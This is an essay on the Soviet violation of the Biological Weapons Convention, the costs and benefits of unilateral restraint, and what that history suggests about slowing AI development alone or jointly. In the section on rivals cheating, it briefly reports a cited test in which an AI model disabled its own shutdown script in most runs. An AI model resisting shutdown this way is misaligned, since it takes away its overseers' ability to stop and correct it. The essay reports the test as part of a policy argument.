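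American weapons experts thought even a gram was an absurdly low estimate of the leak. William Patrick, who had spent decades in the American program, said he and his colleagues "hooted" at it. Intelligence analysts argued that pounds had escaped, and Smithson puts the amount at about 100 grams.

The amount matters because a gram could have escaped from legal vaccine research, whereas pounds would suggest a factory. The study established that the anthrax came from Compound 19 but did not show what the staff were doing there. The best evidence of their work came from people who had been in the program, including Alibek, who said Compound 19 made anthrax on an industrial scale.

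### The defector and the private protests

The anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk had cast suspicion on a military institute. Suspicion reached Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian network, only when Pasechnik defected. He had directed one of the program's main research institutes and was its first high-level scientist to reach the West. Leitenberg dates his defection to late October 1989. British and American officials then questioned him.

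In mid-March 1990 the US and British governments jointly asked Moscow to end the program. Between May 1990 and July 1991 President George H. W. Bush, Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher and other senior officials raised it with Soviet leaders as many as fifteen times. Gorbachev repeatedly told them that no such program existed.

The National Security Archive's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) describes internal papers in which Soviet leaders debated the cover-up during these protests. They decided to keep concealing the program even though a senior scientist was already describing it to the British. According to Leitenberg, the documents leave no doubt that Gorbachev knew the program was illegal and still under way. But Soviet military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev, so he may not have known everything.

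It is less clear why Gorbachev did not end the program. He was losing control of Eastern Europe and several Soviet republics, Moscow was short of food, and by then he was relying on hard-liners, some of whom tried to overthrow him in August 1991. A fight with the military over its most secret program would have been dangerous. Admitting the truth would also have damaged his credibility with Western governments while he was negotiating with them about Germany and nuclear arms. But Leitenberg points out that Gorbachev overcame the Defense Ministry's opposition on other weapons, so political weakness cannot be the whole explanation.

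The American and British governments may have kept their protests private because they wanted Gorbachev's cooperation on Germany and arms control, and because a public accusation might have helped his opponents.

### Yeltsin's admission

Boris Yeltsin, the first president of independent Russia, had been the Communist Party chief in the Sverdlovsk region during the outbreak. In February 1992 he told Bush that the American accusations were true and that the deaths had followed an accident at a military biological facility. In April he signed decrees promising pensions to the victims' families and Russian compliance with the treaty. He repeated both admissions publicly in an interview that May, adding, "We are still deceiving you, Mr. Bush."

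Yeltsin's account of his own part is convenient. He said he had kept quiet for years because nobody had asked him. He also said that the head of the KGB had the production facilities at Sverdlovsk scrapped after the outbreak, and that he learned only later that the work had moved to another region. Wampler and Blanton support the last part of this story, writing that Moscow set up the Stepnogorsk plant in Kazakhstan to replace the anthrax production lost at Sverdlovsk because of the accident.

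Alibek arrived in the United States the same year. His account went well beyond Pasechnik's because he had helped run all of Biopreparat. The Reagan administration had described a large illegal program throughout the 1980s, and many people thought it was exaggerating. Wampler and Blanton conclude that the administration had understated the problem.

The delays depend on the starting date:

| | After the decree of late 1971 | After the 1973 decree on Biopreparat | After the treaty took effect in March 1975 |
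|---|---|---|---|
| Strong suspicion (March 1980) | About 8 years | About 7 years | 5 years |
| First senior insider's testimony (October 1989) | Almost 18 years | About 16 years | 14½ years |
| Private admission (February 1992) | About 20 years | About 18½ years | Almost 17 years |
| Public admission (May 1992) | Almost 20½ years | About 19 years | About 17 years |

These figures may make Western intelligence look better than it was. The suspicion in 1980 came from an accident that happened to kill people in a large city. If the workers had replaced the filter, the first strong evidence might have come from Pasechnik.

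### Why suspicion did not lead to enforcement

For most of the 1980s, the United States publicly accused the Soviet Union of running a biological weapons program, but the accusations did not stop it. The Soviet Union could veto any Security Council investigation, so the United States had no way to force it to open Compound 19 to inspectors.

The American case was also hard to prove to others. It relied on secondhand reports and secret intelligence, and reputable American scientists disputed it. Even if there had been conclusive proof of an airborne release, Moscow could still have said that its scientists had been testing a vaccine, as Russian officers did in the early 1990s.

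After Pasechnik defected, the American and British governments were now confident of the facts, so proof was less of a problem. They still had to decide how far to risk their relationship with Moscow over one issue when they needed Soviet help on many others. They chose persuasion, and the program outlasted the Soviet Union. According to Leitenberg, Russia acknowledged that the program had continued until March 1992.

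### The failed agreement on visits

Yeltsin promised to abolish the program and dismiss the officials who had run it, but according to Leitenberg he did neither. More scientists defected, and Britain and the United States concluded that the work was still going on in September 1992. That month they got Russia to sign the Trilateral Statement, in which it agreed to let foreign visitors into the Defense Ministry's biological facilities.

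From 1993 to 1996, the three governments negotiated how the visits would work, but the talks ended without opening the military laboratories. Leitenberg blames the Russian negotiators for obstructing the talks until they failed. The military officials who had advised Yeltsin to continue the program kept their posts, and Yeltsin lost interest despite repeated appeals from President Bill Clinton.

Foreigners gained much more access to the sites belonging to Biopreparat and the agriculture ministry. American and European programs paid to convert these institutes to civilian work, and in return the staff let visitors see their work. The institutes had lost most of their Soviet funding, so they had a strong reason to cooperate. The Defense Ministry's three main laboratories needed foreign money less and were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg gave his account in 2014.

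### The rejected protocol and the inspections in Iraq

During the 1990s, members of the BWC also negotiated a protocol that would have added inspections to the treaty. The United States refused to support it in 2001, and the negotiations stopped. *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind*, a Russian International Affairs Council commentary strongly critical of Washington, says the American reasons were to protect national security and the drug industry's trade secrets.

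The same commentary lists secret American biodefense projects that the government had left out of its annual declarations to other members. The list comes from a 2006 report by the Arms Control Association, an American organization. In one project, Americans built a mock anthrax plant, and in another they reconstructed and tested a Soviet biological bomb. Such work may have been defensive, but an inspector who found it in Russia would probably have been alarmed.

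Some experts believe no inspection system could reliably verify the treaty. Smithson thinks the UN's experience in Iraq disproves this. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors searched Iraq for banned weapons. Iraq had hidden its germ program among dual-use plants and invented cover stories for its purchases, such as that its health ministry needed 39 tons of the nutrients used to grow bacteria. The inspectors still forced the government to admit that it had made biological agents and put them into weapons.

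The inspectors had advantages they would not have had in the Soviet Union. Iraq had just lost a war, had no veto at the Security Council, and had bought important supplies and bacterial strains abroad. Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had directed the program, also helped the inspectors by fleeing to Jordan in August 1995 with some of its secrets.

Iraq's program was also tiny compared with the Soviet one, with about 500 people working on it by Smithson's estimate. A small program may be easier to hide, so it is impressive that the inspectors uncovered this one. Their success shows that trained people with broad access can expose a disguised biological weapons program, but it is weaker evidence about whether a nuclear power would ever give them that access.

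### Russia's record since then

The United States has never accepted that Russia ended the Soviet program. The State Department charged in 2005 that Russia still had an offensive program, according to Arms Control Today (2005). The department cited Moscow's reluctance to provide information about past and present work, and the influential jobs held by former Soviet weapons officials. In April 2021 it again concluded that Russia had an offensive program and was violating Articles I and II of the Biological Weapons Convention, according to NDU Press (2023), the publisher of the US National Defense University.

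The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) repeats the charge. According to The Washington Times (2025), the department found that the Russian program had "continued and evolved" from the Soviet one.

The reasons the department gave in 2005 justify suspicion but do not prove that Russia is making weapons, because a secretive defensive program might look much the same. American agencies may have better evidence that they cannot publish, and they were right about Sverdlovsk when many outsiders doubted them. Leitenberg, who has little sympathy for Moscow, wrote in 2014 that nobody outside could know whether the closed laboratories were still doing offensive work. He was also troubled that Vladimir Putin had included "genetic" weapons in a 2012 list of arms Russia should develop.

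Russian officials have since denied some of what Yeltsin admitted. In 1998 Lieutenant General Valentin Yevstigneyev, a senior officer in the Defense Ministry's directorate for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, said that Sverdlovsk's military laboratory had held only a few ampoules of anthrax for testing vaccines. He suggested that somebody had spread the disease to discredit the laboratory. He argued that nobody at the base, Compound 19, fell ill and that a single release would have caused new cases for only two or three days. Both points conflict with the 1994 study. The official list of the dead included five residents of Compound 19, and inhaled spores can take weeks to cause disease.

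In 2022 Russia complained to the UN Security Council that the United States was running a military biological program in Ukraine. Russia and China voted for an investigation, the United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. This was Russia's first use of the complaint procedure that the Soviet and American governments had designed half a century earlier. Russia had previously tried to require a Security Council vote before the UN secretary-general could investigate alleged use of biological weapons, but other countries overwhelmingly rejected the idea.

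In June 2026 the American government unexpectedly supported the accusation. ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Reveals Evidence of U.S. Taxpayer-Funded Global Biolab Program* (2026), a press release from the office that oversees American intelligence, announced evidence that the United States had funded more than 120 laboratories in over 30 countries, including Ukraine. It said that one Ukrainian laboratory probably held dangerous pathogens and was vulnerable to a Russian attack.

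The Pandora Report (2026), a biodefense newsletter, accused the intelligence director, Tulsi Gabbard, of echoing Russian disinformation. The Russian International Affairs Council cited the release as support for Moscow's concerns and suggested that one laboratory might have been storing Soviet-era weapons. But public health laboratories routinely keep dangerous pathogens, so neither American funding nor the presence of such pathogens is evidence of a weapons program.

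### The AI proposal and the talks in 2026

On September 23, 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust." This was a surprise because the US government had resisted verification proposals for more than two decades. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) reports that Russia called the proposal "brilliant." Fluegel thought diplomats should use the president's interest to strengthen the treaty in other ways, even though AI could not solve the verification problem alone.

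The White House published no plan. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) describes a lunchtime event that American officials held in Geneva on December 15. Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno suggested there that AI could help governments fill out their annual declarations, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned effective verification only at the end, without connecting it to AI. That day's formal meeting of treaty members could not start properly because Russia had blocked the agenda.

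The Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that AI could help the convention's members compare and interpret information but could not create a verification system they had not agreed to. That information is also limited. According to the Russian International Affairs Council, 100 members, just over half, submitted annual declarations in 2026, down from a record 122 the year before. Only about a third of the declarations were public, and a government with a secret program would presumably leave it out of its declaration.

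Meanwhile, a working group that treaty members set up in 2022 has been negotiating a package of improvements. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that by the end of August, delegates had agreed on 93.5 percent of the text, either formally or in informal talks. Success is further off than that figure suggests, because the group works by consensus and members can withdraw their agreement to individual passages if the whole report fails. Iran and Russia had objected at recent sessions. The United States had questioned the phrase "legally-binding" in the section on verification, less than a year after Trump's speech.

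The group's last scheduled session runs from December 7 to 11, 2026, and it is supposed to report to a review conference in 2027. The Trench wrote after the December 2025 meetings that the draft would set up another working group, not a team of inspectors. The new group would develop verification measures, which might or might not be legally binding.

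## Did the United States lose anything by stopping?

The most obvious loss was the ability to retaliate in kind against a biological attack. Once Pine Bluff had closed, a later president who wanted biological weapons in a crisis would not have had them in time. But the arsenal Nixon gave up was small and would have needed much more money before it could deter anyone. National Security Council staff noted that keeping a full capability would mean expanding the program.

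Nuclear weapons covered most of the military risk. The one exception the council's staff identified was a secret attack that might kill a large part of the population without the government detecting it or learning who was responsible. A stock of anthrax would not have helped with that either, because a president cannot retaliate against an unknown attacker.

The loss of expertise was more serious. The Army had spent 25 years learning how to grow and spread these organisms, and some of that knowledge came only from large outdoor trials. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *Annual Review of United States Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970) reported that the government had held no open-air biological tests in the period under review and planned none.

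Some experts stayed, however. *Germs*, a book by *New York Times* journalists, describes how William Patrick, who held five patents and had run product development at Fort Detrick, stayed to do defensive work. In 1985 the FBI sent for him when it needed an expert on a religious cult's attack in Oregon. The Army also kept laboratory quantities of the agents. Its infectious disease institute, USAMRIID (1970), reported that it was studying how infections of military importance develop and how to prevent and treat biological warfare casualties. Civilian biology carried on, and scientists in California made the breakthroughs in combining DNA without help from a weapons program.

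In early 1970, a Quaker-sponsored research project argued that Nixon's speech required virtually no change in what the United States was doing (*Little or No Change Indicated in U.S. CBW Activities*, Federation of American Scientists newsletter). That was fair about Vietnam but wrong about biological weapons, since the Army later destroyed its stocks and handed over its production plant.

The United States might also have traded its biological weapons for concessions. The best evidence for this is the history of chemical weapons, which Nixon kept. The treaty that banned them in the 1990s has inspectors, unlike the biological weapons treaty. But it came more than twenty years after the biological treaty, and in the meantime the Soviet Union built up thousands of tons of chemical weapons to match the American ones.

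The political scientist Robert Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, offers a different explanation for why the chemical weapons ban has inspectors and the biological weapons ban does not. Governments thought chemical weapons were more effective on the battlefield, so they cared more about catching violations. Some powerful countries could accept an unmonitored ban on biological weapons because they had other weapons they considered better. If Trager is right, keeping the American biological arsenal would not have gained the United States much in negotiations.

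### Defending against an unknown arsenal

The Soviet program gives critics a better argument, because American doctors were not preparing for the resistant strains that Biopreparat developed. Vaccine developers have to know which organism to prepare for, and the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group reported in 1970 that the United States had no useful intelligence on Soviet production and stockpiles.

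An American offensive program might have helped, because scientists trying to build a resistant strain themselves would have learned early that it was possible and could have told intelligence analysts what to look for. This knowledge is the most plausible thing the United States lost by stopping, although nobody can say how large the loss was. Nixon's order allowed research into offensive methods where defense required it, so the government could have recovered some of this knowledge without making weapons. Laird's plan left only about $10 million a year for all biological research, and work on detecting an attack received about $2 million in government funding, though the renunciation did not require budgets this small.

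The record before 1969 also gives little reason to think that an offensive program would have produced good defenses. After about 25 years of weapons work, the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group found that the United States had no detection system in use or in prospect, and no effective way to protect people against a large attack or one that used several agents at once.

The Soviet Union never used its biological weapons against the United States, but this is fairly weak evidence that stopping was safe, because Soviet doctrine apparently reserved these weapons for a total war. That war never came, perhaps because of nuclear deterrence and perhaps partly through luck.

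But a critic also has to explain what the canceled policy would have gained the United States. In a total war, American germs would have reached the Soviet Union weeks after nuclear missiles had destroyed it. The United States was exposed to a secret Soviet arsenal, but it would probably have faced one even if Nixon had kept the American one.

### What stopping saved

Stopping saved the United States a small sum, roughly $26 million a year. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group expected destroying the stocks to cost $11.5 million, which the savings would cover in a little over five months. The net savings to taxpayers were smaller, because the health department took over some of the buildings and had to pay for the work done there.

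Nobody can know how many accidents the United States avoided by stopping. The Sverdlovsk accident showed how much harm one missing filter at an anthrax plant could do, and Pine Bluff was the same general kind of plant. Every production run, shipment and outdoor trial carried some risk, and the United States stopped nearly all of them. It kept handling small quantities in laboratories, so some danger remained.

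It is harder to tell whether American restraint discouraged other countries. Many states had the industry to make biological weapons, but few seem to have done so. Trager observes that only Syria has recently claimed to possess them, and that a scientist today could not admit to working on them. He thinks the treaty probably made these weapons much less important, despite the huge Soviet violation.

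Counting the countries that admit to having biological weapons is unreliable, since Iraq and the Soviet Union both denied having theirs. Trager concedes that nobody can know with much certainty what countries would have built without a treaty. He thinks they would have used biological weapons more, because some leaders like to shock and intimidate their rivals and their own people, which is hard to do with a weapon they have to deny having.

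The United States also gained the treaty itself, which the renunciation had helped make possible. Alva Myrdal, the Swedish disarmament ambassador, called the American step the only postwar case of "true disarmament" that removed weapons from an arsenal. After Pasechnik defected, Bush and Thatcher could point to the Soviet Union's promise under the treaty when they pressed Gorbachev to end the program.

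### A simple test

A little algebra helps to separate the arguments. Suppose a country is deciding whether to stop, and if it carries on, its rival will carry on too. Give that outcome a value of zero and measure everything else against it:

- *g* is what the country gains if both sides stop.
- *d* is what it loses if it stops and the rival does not.
- *s* is what stopping saves in any case, such as money and accidents.
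- *h* is the chance that the rival follows.

If the rival follows, the country ends up with *g* + *s*. If the rival carries on, the country ends up with *s* − *d*. Weighting each result by its probability gives the average value of stopping:

*h*(*g* + *s*) + (1 − *h*)(*s* − *d*) = *s* − *d* + *h*(*g* + *d*)

Stopping pays when this is greater than zero. Moving *s* − *d* to the other side and dividing by *g* + *d* gives the threshold:

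*h* > (*d* − *s*) / (*g* + *d*)

The American decision in 1969 can be illustrated with *d* = 1, *s* = 2 and *g* = 10. These values reflect a judgment that a nuclear power lost little by giving up germs, that the savings were somewhat larger than the loss, and that the world would have been much safer if both sides had stopped. The threshold is then −1/11. Since a probability cannot be negative, stopping is the better choice even if the rival is certain to cheat, in which case the country still gains 2 − 1 = 1.

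Somebody who thinks the United States lost more will get a different answer:

| Loss from stopping alone (*d*) | Savings (*s*) | Gain if both stop (*g*) | How likely the rival must be to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | Any chance will do, including none |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | More than 20% |
| 20 | 2 | 10 | More than 60% |

*d* includes only the extra harm from facing Soviet biological weapons without American ones. Counting the whole danger of the Soviet arsenal would make *d* too large, because the Soviet Union would also have had an arsenal if both sides had continued, which is the outcome scored as zero. To defend a value as high as 20, one would have to argue that American biological weapons could have prevented or softened an attack when American nuclear weapons could not, or that stopping greatly damaged American defenses.

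The formula treats *h* as fixed, although the way a country stops can change it. Destroying weapons in front of reporters may reassure a rival, but the prospect of being the only country with the weapon may tempt it. The formula also gives the rival only two choices, and the Soviet Union took a third by signing the treaty and breaking it in secret. This gave the United States part of *g*, in the form of a treaty and a stronger norm. But the secrecy also raised *d*, since a country that thinks its rival has stopped may neglect its defenses.

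The calculation uses averages, but a cautious government might reasonably refuse to accept a small chance of disaster even when the average outcome looks good. It also compares stopping only with carrying on, and omits the option of keeping the weapons while negotiating.

All the values in the formula are judgments. No common unit measures both a norm against germ warfare and a missing vaccine, so a determined person could choose numbers to support either side. The formula is still useful because it shows what the disagreement over 1969 is about. Whether the Soviet Union would cheat mattered only if the savings were smaller than the loss, and then it mattered a lot.

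### Gorbachev's moratorium and Bush's nuclear cuts

In July 1985 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing nuclear weapons and invited the United States to do the same. The Soviet moratorium lasted 19 months, during which the United States carried out more than 20 tests. Bidgood and Revill compare this moratorium with Nixon's renunciation and with American nuclear cuts in 1991.

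President Ronald Reagan's officials remembered that Nikita Khrushchev had begun a testing moratorium in 1958 and abruptly resumed testing three years later. They also suspected that the Soviet Union had just finished an unusually large round of tests, while the United States was still modernizing its nuclear forces. Reagan told reporters that a joint halt would have prevented the Americans from catching up. Gorbachev had sent him a private letter only a day before his public announcement, and many in Washington considered the initiative propaganda.

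Gorbachev ended his moratorium on nuclear tests after an American test in February 1987, but by then American and Soviet experts were meeting regularly to discuss test limits. The two countries ran a joint experiment in verifying tests in 1988, and in 1990 they ratified two testing treaties from the 1970s. Bidgood and Revill think the moratorium helped revive the subject of test limits.

The 1991 cuts went much better. On September 27 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, remove similar weapons from surface ships and attack submarines, and take its strategic bombers off alert. He planned to do this whatever Moscow did. Gorbachev announced comparable measures eight days later. The following January Bush offered more cuts, and Yeltsin answered the next day.

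A failed coup in Moscow that August had made Bush worry about who controlled the Soviet warheads. Both governments also needed to save money, and a Soviet official estimated that Gorbachev's measures would save 11 billion rubles. Bush gave up little that his own officials wanted. The Navy was already interested in removing nuclear Tomahawk missiles from its surface ships, and Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser, called one of the canceled weapons "a terrible program." In the formula, *s* was large for Bush and *d* was small, much as they had been for Nixon, but in 1991 the rival also wanted to cut.

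| | US biological weapons, 1969 | Soviet test moratorium, 1985 | US nuclear cuts, 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of the weapons | US arsenal small; Soviet program stagnant but about to expand | Soviet modernization slowing; US modernization under way | Both sides had largely finished modernizing |
| Relations | Hostile, with détente still to come | Distrustful but improving | Friendly |
| Private notice to the rival | None known | A letter, one day earlier | A briefing and a telephone call the same day |
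| Response | A treaty in 1972, and a secret expansion | No halt; talks on testing later | Similar cuts within eight days |

### When do rivals answer restraint with restraint?

Bidgood and Revill conclude that a rival is more likely to reciprocate once weapons development has leveled off on both sides. Biological weapons development seemed to have leveled off in 1969, but Ovchinnikov's proposal soon gave Soviet leaders a reason to start again. A government that relies on this conclusion has to judge what its rival will do next, and its intelligence on that may be much worse than on what the rival already has.

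The study also finds that some trust has to exist before the gesture. Bush and Gorbachev had dealt with each other for years and had just cooperated against Iraq, so Gorbachev had little trouble believing Bush. Reagan's officials hardly knew Gorbachev in 1985. Restraint therefore works least well as a signal between rivals who distrust each other, even though they need such signals most.

Bidgood and Revill turn these findings into advice. A government should tell its rival privately before it tells the public, and explain exactly what it is giving up and keeping. If it wants the rival to reciprocate, it should choose a step that requires a real sacrifice and is hard to reverse, when both sides are at a similar stage of modernization. It should show publicly that it has kept its word, whether or not anyone believes it, and prepare for the negotiations that might follow.

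Nixon did some of this by destroying the stocks openly and backing a specific draft treaty. But he apparently did not consult Moscow first, and the United States did not give up much by taking the step.

Stopping alone is easiest to justify when a country gives up little, but a rival learns little from seeing it give up something it did not want. Soviet officers who knew that the Pentagon had no use for biological weapons could fully believe the renunciation without concluding that the United States had become less dangerous. Giving up something the Pentagon valued would have been more convincing, but the United States would also have lost more if the Soviet Union ignored it.

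Bidgood and Revill acknowledge that three Soviet and American cases cannot prove general rules. They also judge the 1969 renunciation mainly by the treaty that followed and give little attention to the program Moscow was building at the time. The renunciation was a delayed success by their measure, but a failure for more than twenty years if the goal was to get the Soviet Union to stop making biological weapons.

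More recent attempts have had mixed results. In 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of ground-launched anti-satellite missiles. The UN General Assembly endorsed the idea, but Russia and China objected. In an essay published with the study, Tong Zhao suggests letting countries outside the rivalry propose such measures, because Russia and China are more likely to resist proposals from the United States.

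Russia said in 2019 that it would not deploy intermediate-range missiles in any region unless the United States did so first. The United States had just announced that it was leaving the treaty banning those missiles, and accused Russia of violating it. American officials showed no interest in discussing the offer until early 2022, and Russia ended its moratorium in August 2025. Dmitry Stefanovich, another contributor, thinks the moratorium slowed the arms race in Europe somewhat. He also mentions the possibility that Russia did not deploy the missiles because it could not yet build enough of them.

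## What do people conclude from the case about slowing AI alone?

People arguing about an AI slowdown mostly draw on the history of nuclear arms control, and few of them discuss the Biological Weapons Convention at any length. Some expect rivals to cheat and think restraint would only let them take the lead. Others think Cold War treaties prove that rivals can agree, and some would accept a slowdown only if it were joint and verifiable. A few would have the US slow down alone, within limits, by giving up part of its lead to work on safety.

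### Rivals will cheat

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China wants AI agreements because it is behind and "intends to cheat." They say American courts would make American companies obey an agreement, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not have to. They cite as precedents Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet violations of nuclear agreements.

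They don't mention Biopreparat, which would have been a better example. The Soviet Union broke the BWC from the day it took effect, and for most of the time it was cheating, nobody outside could prove it. But the biological case also weakens their conclusion, since there is no sign that cheating gave Moscow an advantage it could use. A lead in AI might be much easier to use. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the company that makes the Claude models, says a government could field a new military capability within weeks of having the model.

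Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to move "as quickly as possible" and to deny advanced chips to China. Yet they describe a test in which an OpenAI model disabled its own shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs when researchers had not told it to allow the shutdown. They conclude that controlling the spread of such models is very important, but they do not consider whether hurrying would make accidents more likely.

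Leavy (2026) made a similar argument for a general audience in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. James Lewis, writing for CEPA, an American think tank, is more cautious. He thinks AI agreements are premature because governments do not yet share a sense of danger like the one that followed the Cuban Missile Crisis. He also warns that China might negotiate just to hamper the United States, as he says Soviet and Chinese diplomats have done before. He discusses the BWC mainly to show how hard it is to control dual-use equipment, such as the brewery equipment that governments once considered restricting.

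### The Red Lines dispute

The organizers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a 2025 appeal for international limits on AI, drew a more hopeful lesson. They said the Biological Weapons Convention and other treaties negotiated and ratified at the height of the Cold War proved that governments could cooperate despite mutual distrust.

A reader objected online that the BWC was a bad example because it had no verification, the United States had already given up its weapons, and the Soviet Union massively expanded its program after signing. One of the organizers replied that their text mentioned enforcement and verification because they knew about this problem. The organizer thought an inspection agency like the one for nuclear energy would help a great deal, and offered to look into adding a caveat.

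The reader had one detail wrong, because Soviet leaders approved the expansion before they signed the Biological Weapons Convention. This means they never intended to comply, which makes the convention an even worse precedent. The organizers' description of the period is also slightly inaccurate, because the US and Soviet governments were pursuing détente by 1972.

The BWC shows that distrustful rivals can agree on a treaty's text when neither has to let inspectors in. But the organizer accepts in the reply that an AI agreement would need verification, and the BWC is not evidence that rivals would agree to that. Supporters of an AI treaty would do better to cite nuclear agreements that included inspections.

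### Slowing down together

Anthropic did roughly that in June 2026, when it called for a global mechanism to slow or pause AI development. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the company offered the agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. It said all the leading developers would have to take part and credibly show that they had slowed. A summary from Fudan University adds that Anthropic expected much less from a pause by one company, because its competitors would overtake it. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who writes about algorithms, told Scientific American that he didn't think the call was genuine.

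In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier," that asked Washington to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the signers said "intense competitive pressure" prevented any company from slowing down alone. According to Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of its other founders. The petition is good evidence of worry inside the industry, but the signers asked for the means to slow everyone later, not for their own employers to slow down at once.

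Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, argue that the closer the race, the stronger the case for a truce. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets shot. In their example, a runner who starts nine and a half miles ahead might reasonably race, but two runners who start level should agree to cancel it.

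They concede that each step ahead in AI may be worth more than the last. But they think this gives a country reason to race only if it is already well ahead. When two countries are nearly level, each can match the other's spending and neither gains much. They propose a joint American and Chinese laboratory, with enough openness about AI work elsewhere to reassure both governments that the laboratory has the best models. They cite New START as a precedent, under which the United States and Russia reduced their nuclear arsenals and checked each other's compliance until the arrangement broke down in 2023.

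Anthropic's *2028* takes nearly the opposite view of timing. It agrees that a close race discourages safety work, but says talks with China will go best while the United States has a large lead.

The Cold War record mostly supports Goldstein and Salib's view. Missile talks succeeded after each side could devastate the other, and the 1991 nuclear cuts came when both had largely finished modernizing. Reagan refused to join Gorbachev's test moratorium partly because a halt would have kept the Americans from catching up. China could raise the same objection about AI today. A large American lead may give Washington more to offer, but it also gives Beijing a reason not to agree to a freeze.

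The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, would combine joint and unilateral steps. In July 2026 it proposed delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, explains that the group would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China still seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

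This is a unilateral pause used as an opening offer, much like Gorbachev's moratorium. The United States would sacrifice far more by pausing than it did by giving up germ weapons, so Chinese officials would have more reason to take the offer seriously. But Gorbachev's moratorium was also a significant sacrifice, and the United States did not join it.

### Spending part of the lead

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei favors slowing AI development without stopping it. He worries most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models, faster and faster. He proposes three steps. First, Anthropic would immediately give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian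 governments.

Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'*, reports how Amodei rated the chances of different agreements with Beijing. He considered a ban on using AI to make biological weapons feasible, a speed limit on self-improvement, modeled on the nuclear arms talks of the 1970s, on the edge of possible, and a full pause unlikely any time soon. Until such agreements exist, democracies can slow down only as far as the American lead allows. Amodei therefore wants to keep advanced chips away from China and stop Chinese companies from copying American models.

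Like Amodei, Dodge and Hochberg want strict chip controls to secure a lead, and they cite estimates that the West could keep its hardware advantage for five to ten years. They would extend the lead as far as possible, while Amodei would use some of it to make the technology safer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the chip controls and agrees that the lead is big enough for reasonable precautions, though he considers Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate.

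Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a complete stop as "infeasible and undesirable." A reader of StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, illustrated the reasoning with invented numbers. If things go well 80 percent of the time when Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly, but only 60 percent when a competitor does, Anthropic would make the world more dangerous by dropping out. But nobody can check these percentages, and every company can believe that it is the careful one.

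The precedents that people choose tend to suit their conclusions:

| Position | Held by | Historical precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals will cheat | Dodge and Hochberg | Versailles Treaty; Soviet nuclear arms control |
| Agreements are premature | Lewis, for CEPA | Cuban Missile Crisis; the BWC; Soviet and Chinese negotiating tactics |
| Rivals can agree | Global Call for AI Red Lines | The BWC, among other treaties |
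| Slow down together | Goldstein and Salib | New START |
| Slow down within the lead | Amodei | Bank supervisors, for the evaluators; 1970s nuclear talks, for a speed limit |

### How much delay can a lead buy?

Giving up biological weapons was close to all or nothing, and the United States could not have reversed it quickly. A country that slows its AI development keeps its chips, researchers and existing models. It can restrict only the most dangerous work, set an end date for the restrictions, and speed up again if a rival gets too close.

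If the rival carries on, a country that slows down should therefore lose less than one that renounces the technology. But a slowdown is also a less convincing signal because it is easier to reverse, and Bidgood and Revill advise choosing steps that are hard to reverse.

The cost is easy to work out in a simple case. Let *L* be the lead in months, meaning the time the rival would need at its normal pace to get where the leader is now. The leader then works at a fraction *f* of its normal speed for *t* months, while the rival keeps going as before. The leader makes *ft* months of progress and the rival makes *t*, so the remaining lead is:

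*L* − (1 − *f*)*t*

If a country with a seven-month lead works at half speed for six months, it loses three months of its lead and has four left. The whole lead would last 14 months at half speed, or seven months if the country stopped completely.

The rival's pace may change as well. If the rival works at *r* times its normal speed, the remaining lead is *L* − (*r* − *f*)*t*:

| Leader's speed | Duration | Rival's speed | What is left of a seven-month lead |
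|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 6 months | Normal | 4 months |
| Stopped | 6 months | Normal | 1 month |
| Half | 12 months | Normal | 1 month |
| Half | 6 months | 20% slower | 5.2 months |
| Half | 6 months | 20% faster | 2.8 months |

China could plausibly slow down even without an agreement. Anthropic says Chinese companies have kept up partly through distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one. If American models improved more slowly, there would be less to copy. But China might instead spend more, seeing a chance to catch up. And if Chinese spies stole the finished model, the Americans would lose their lead immediately, however fast they were working.

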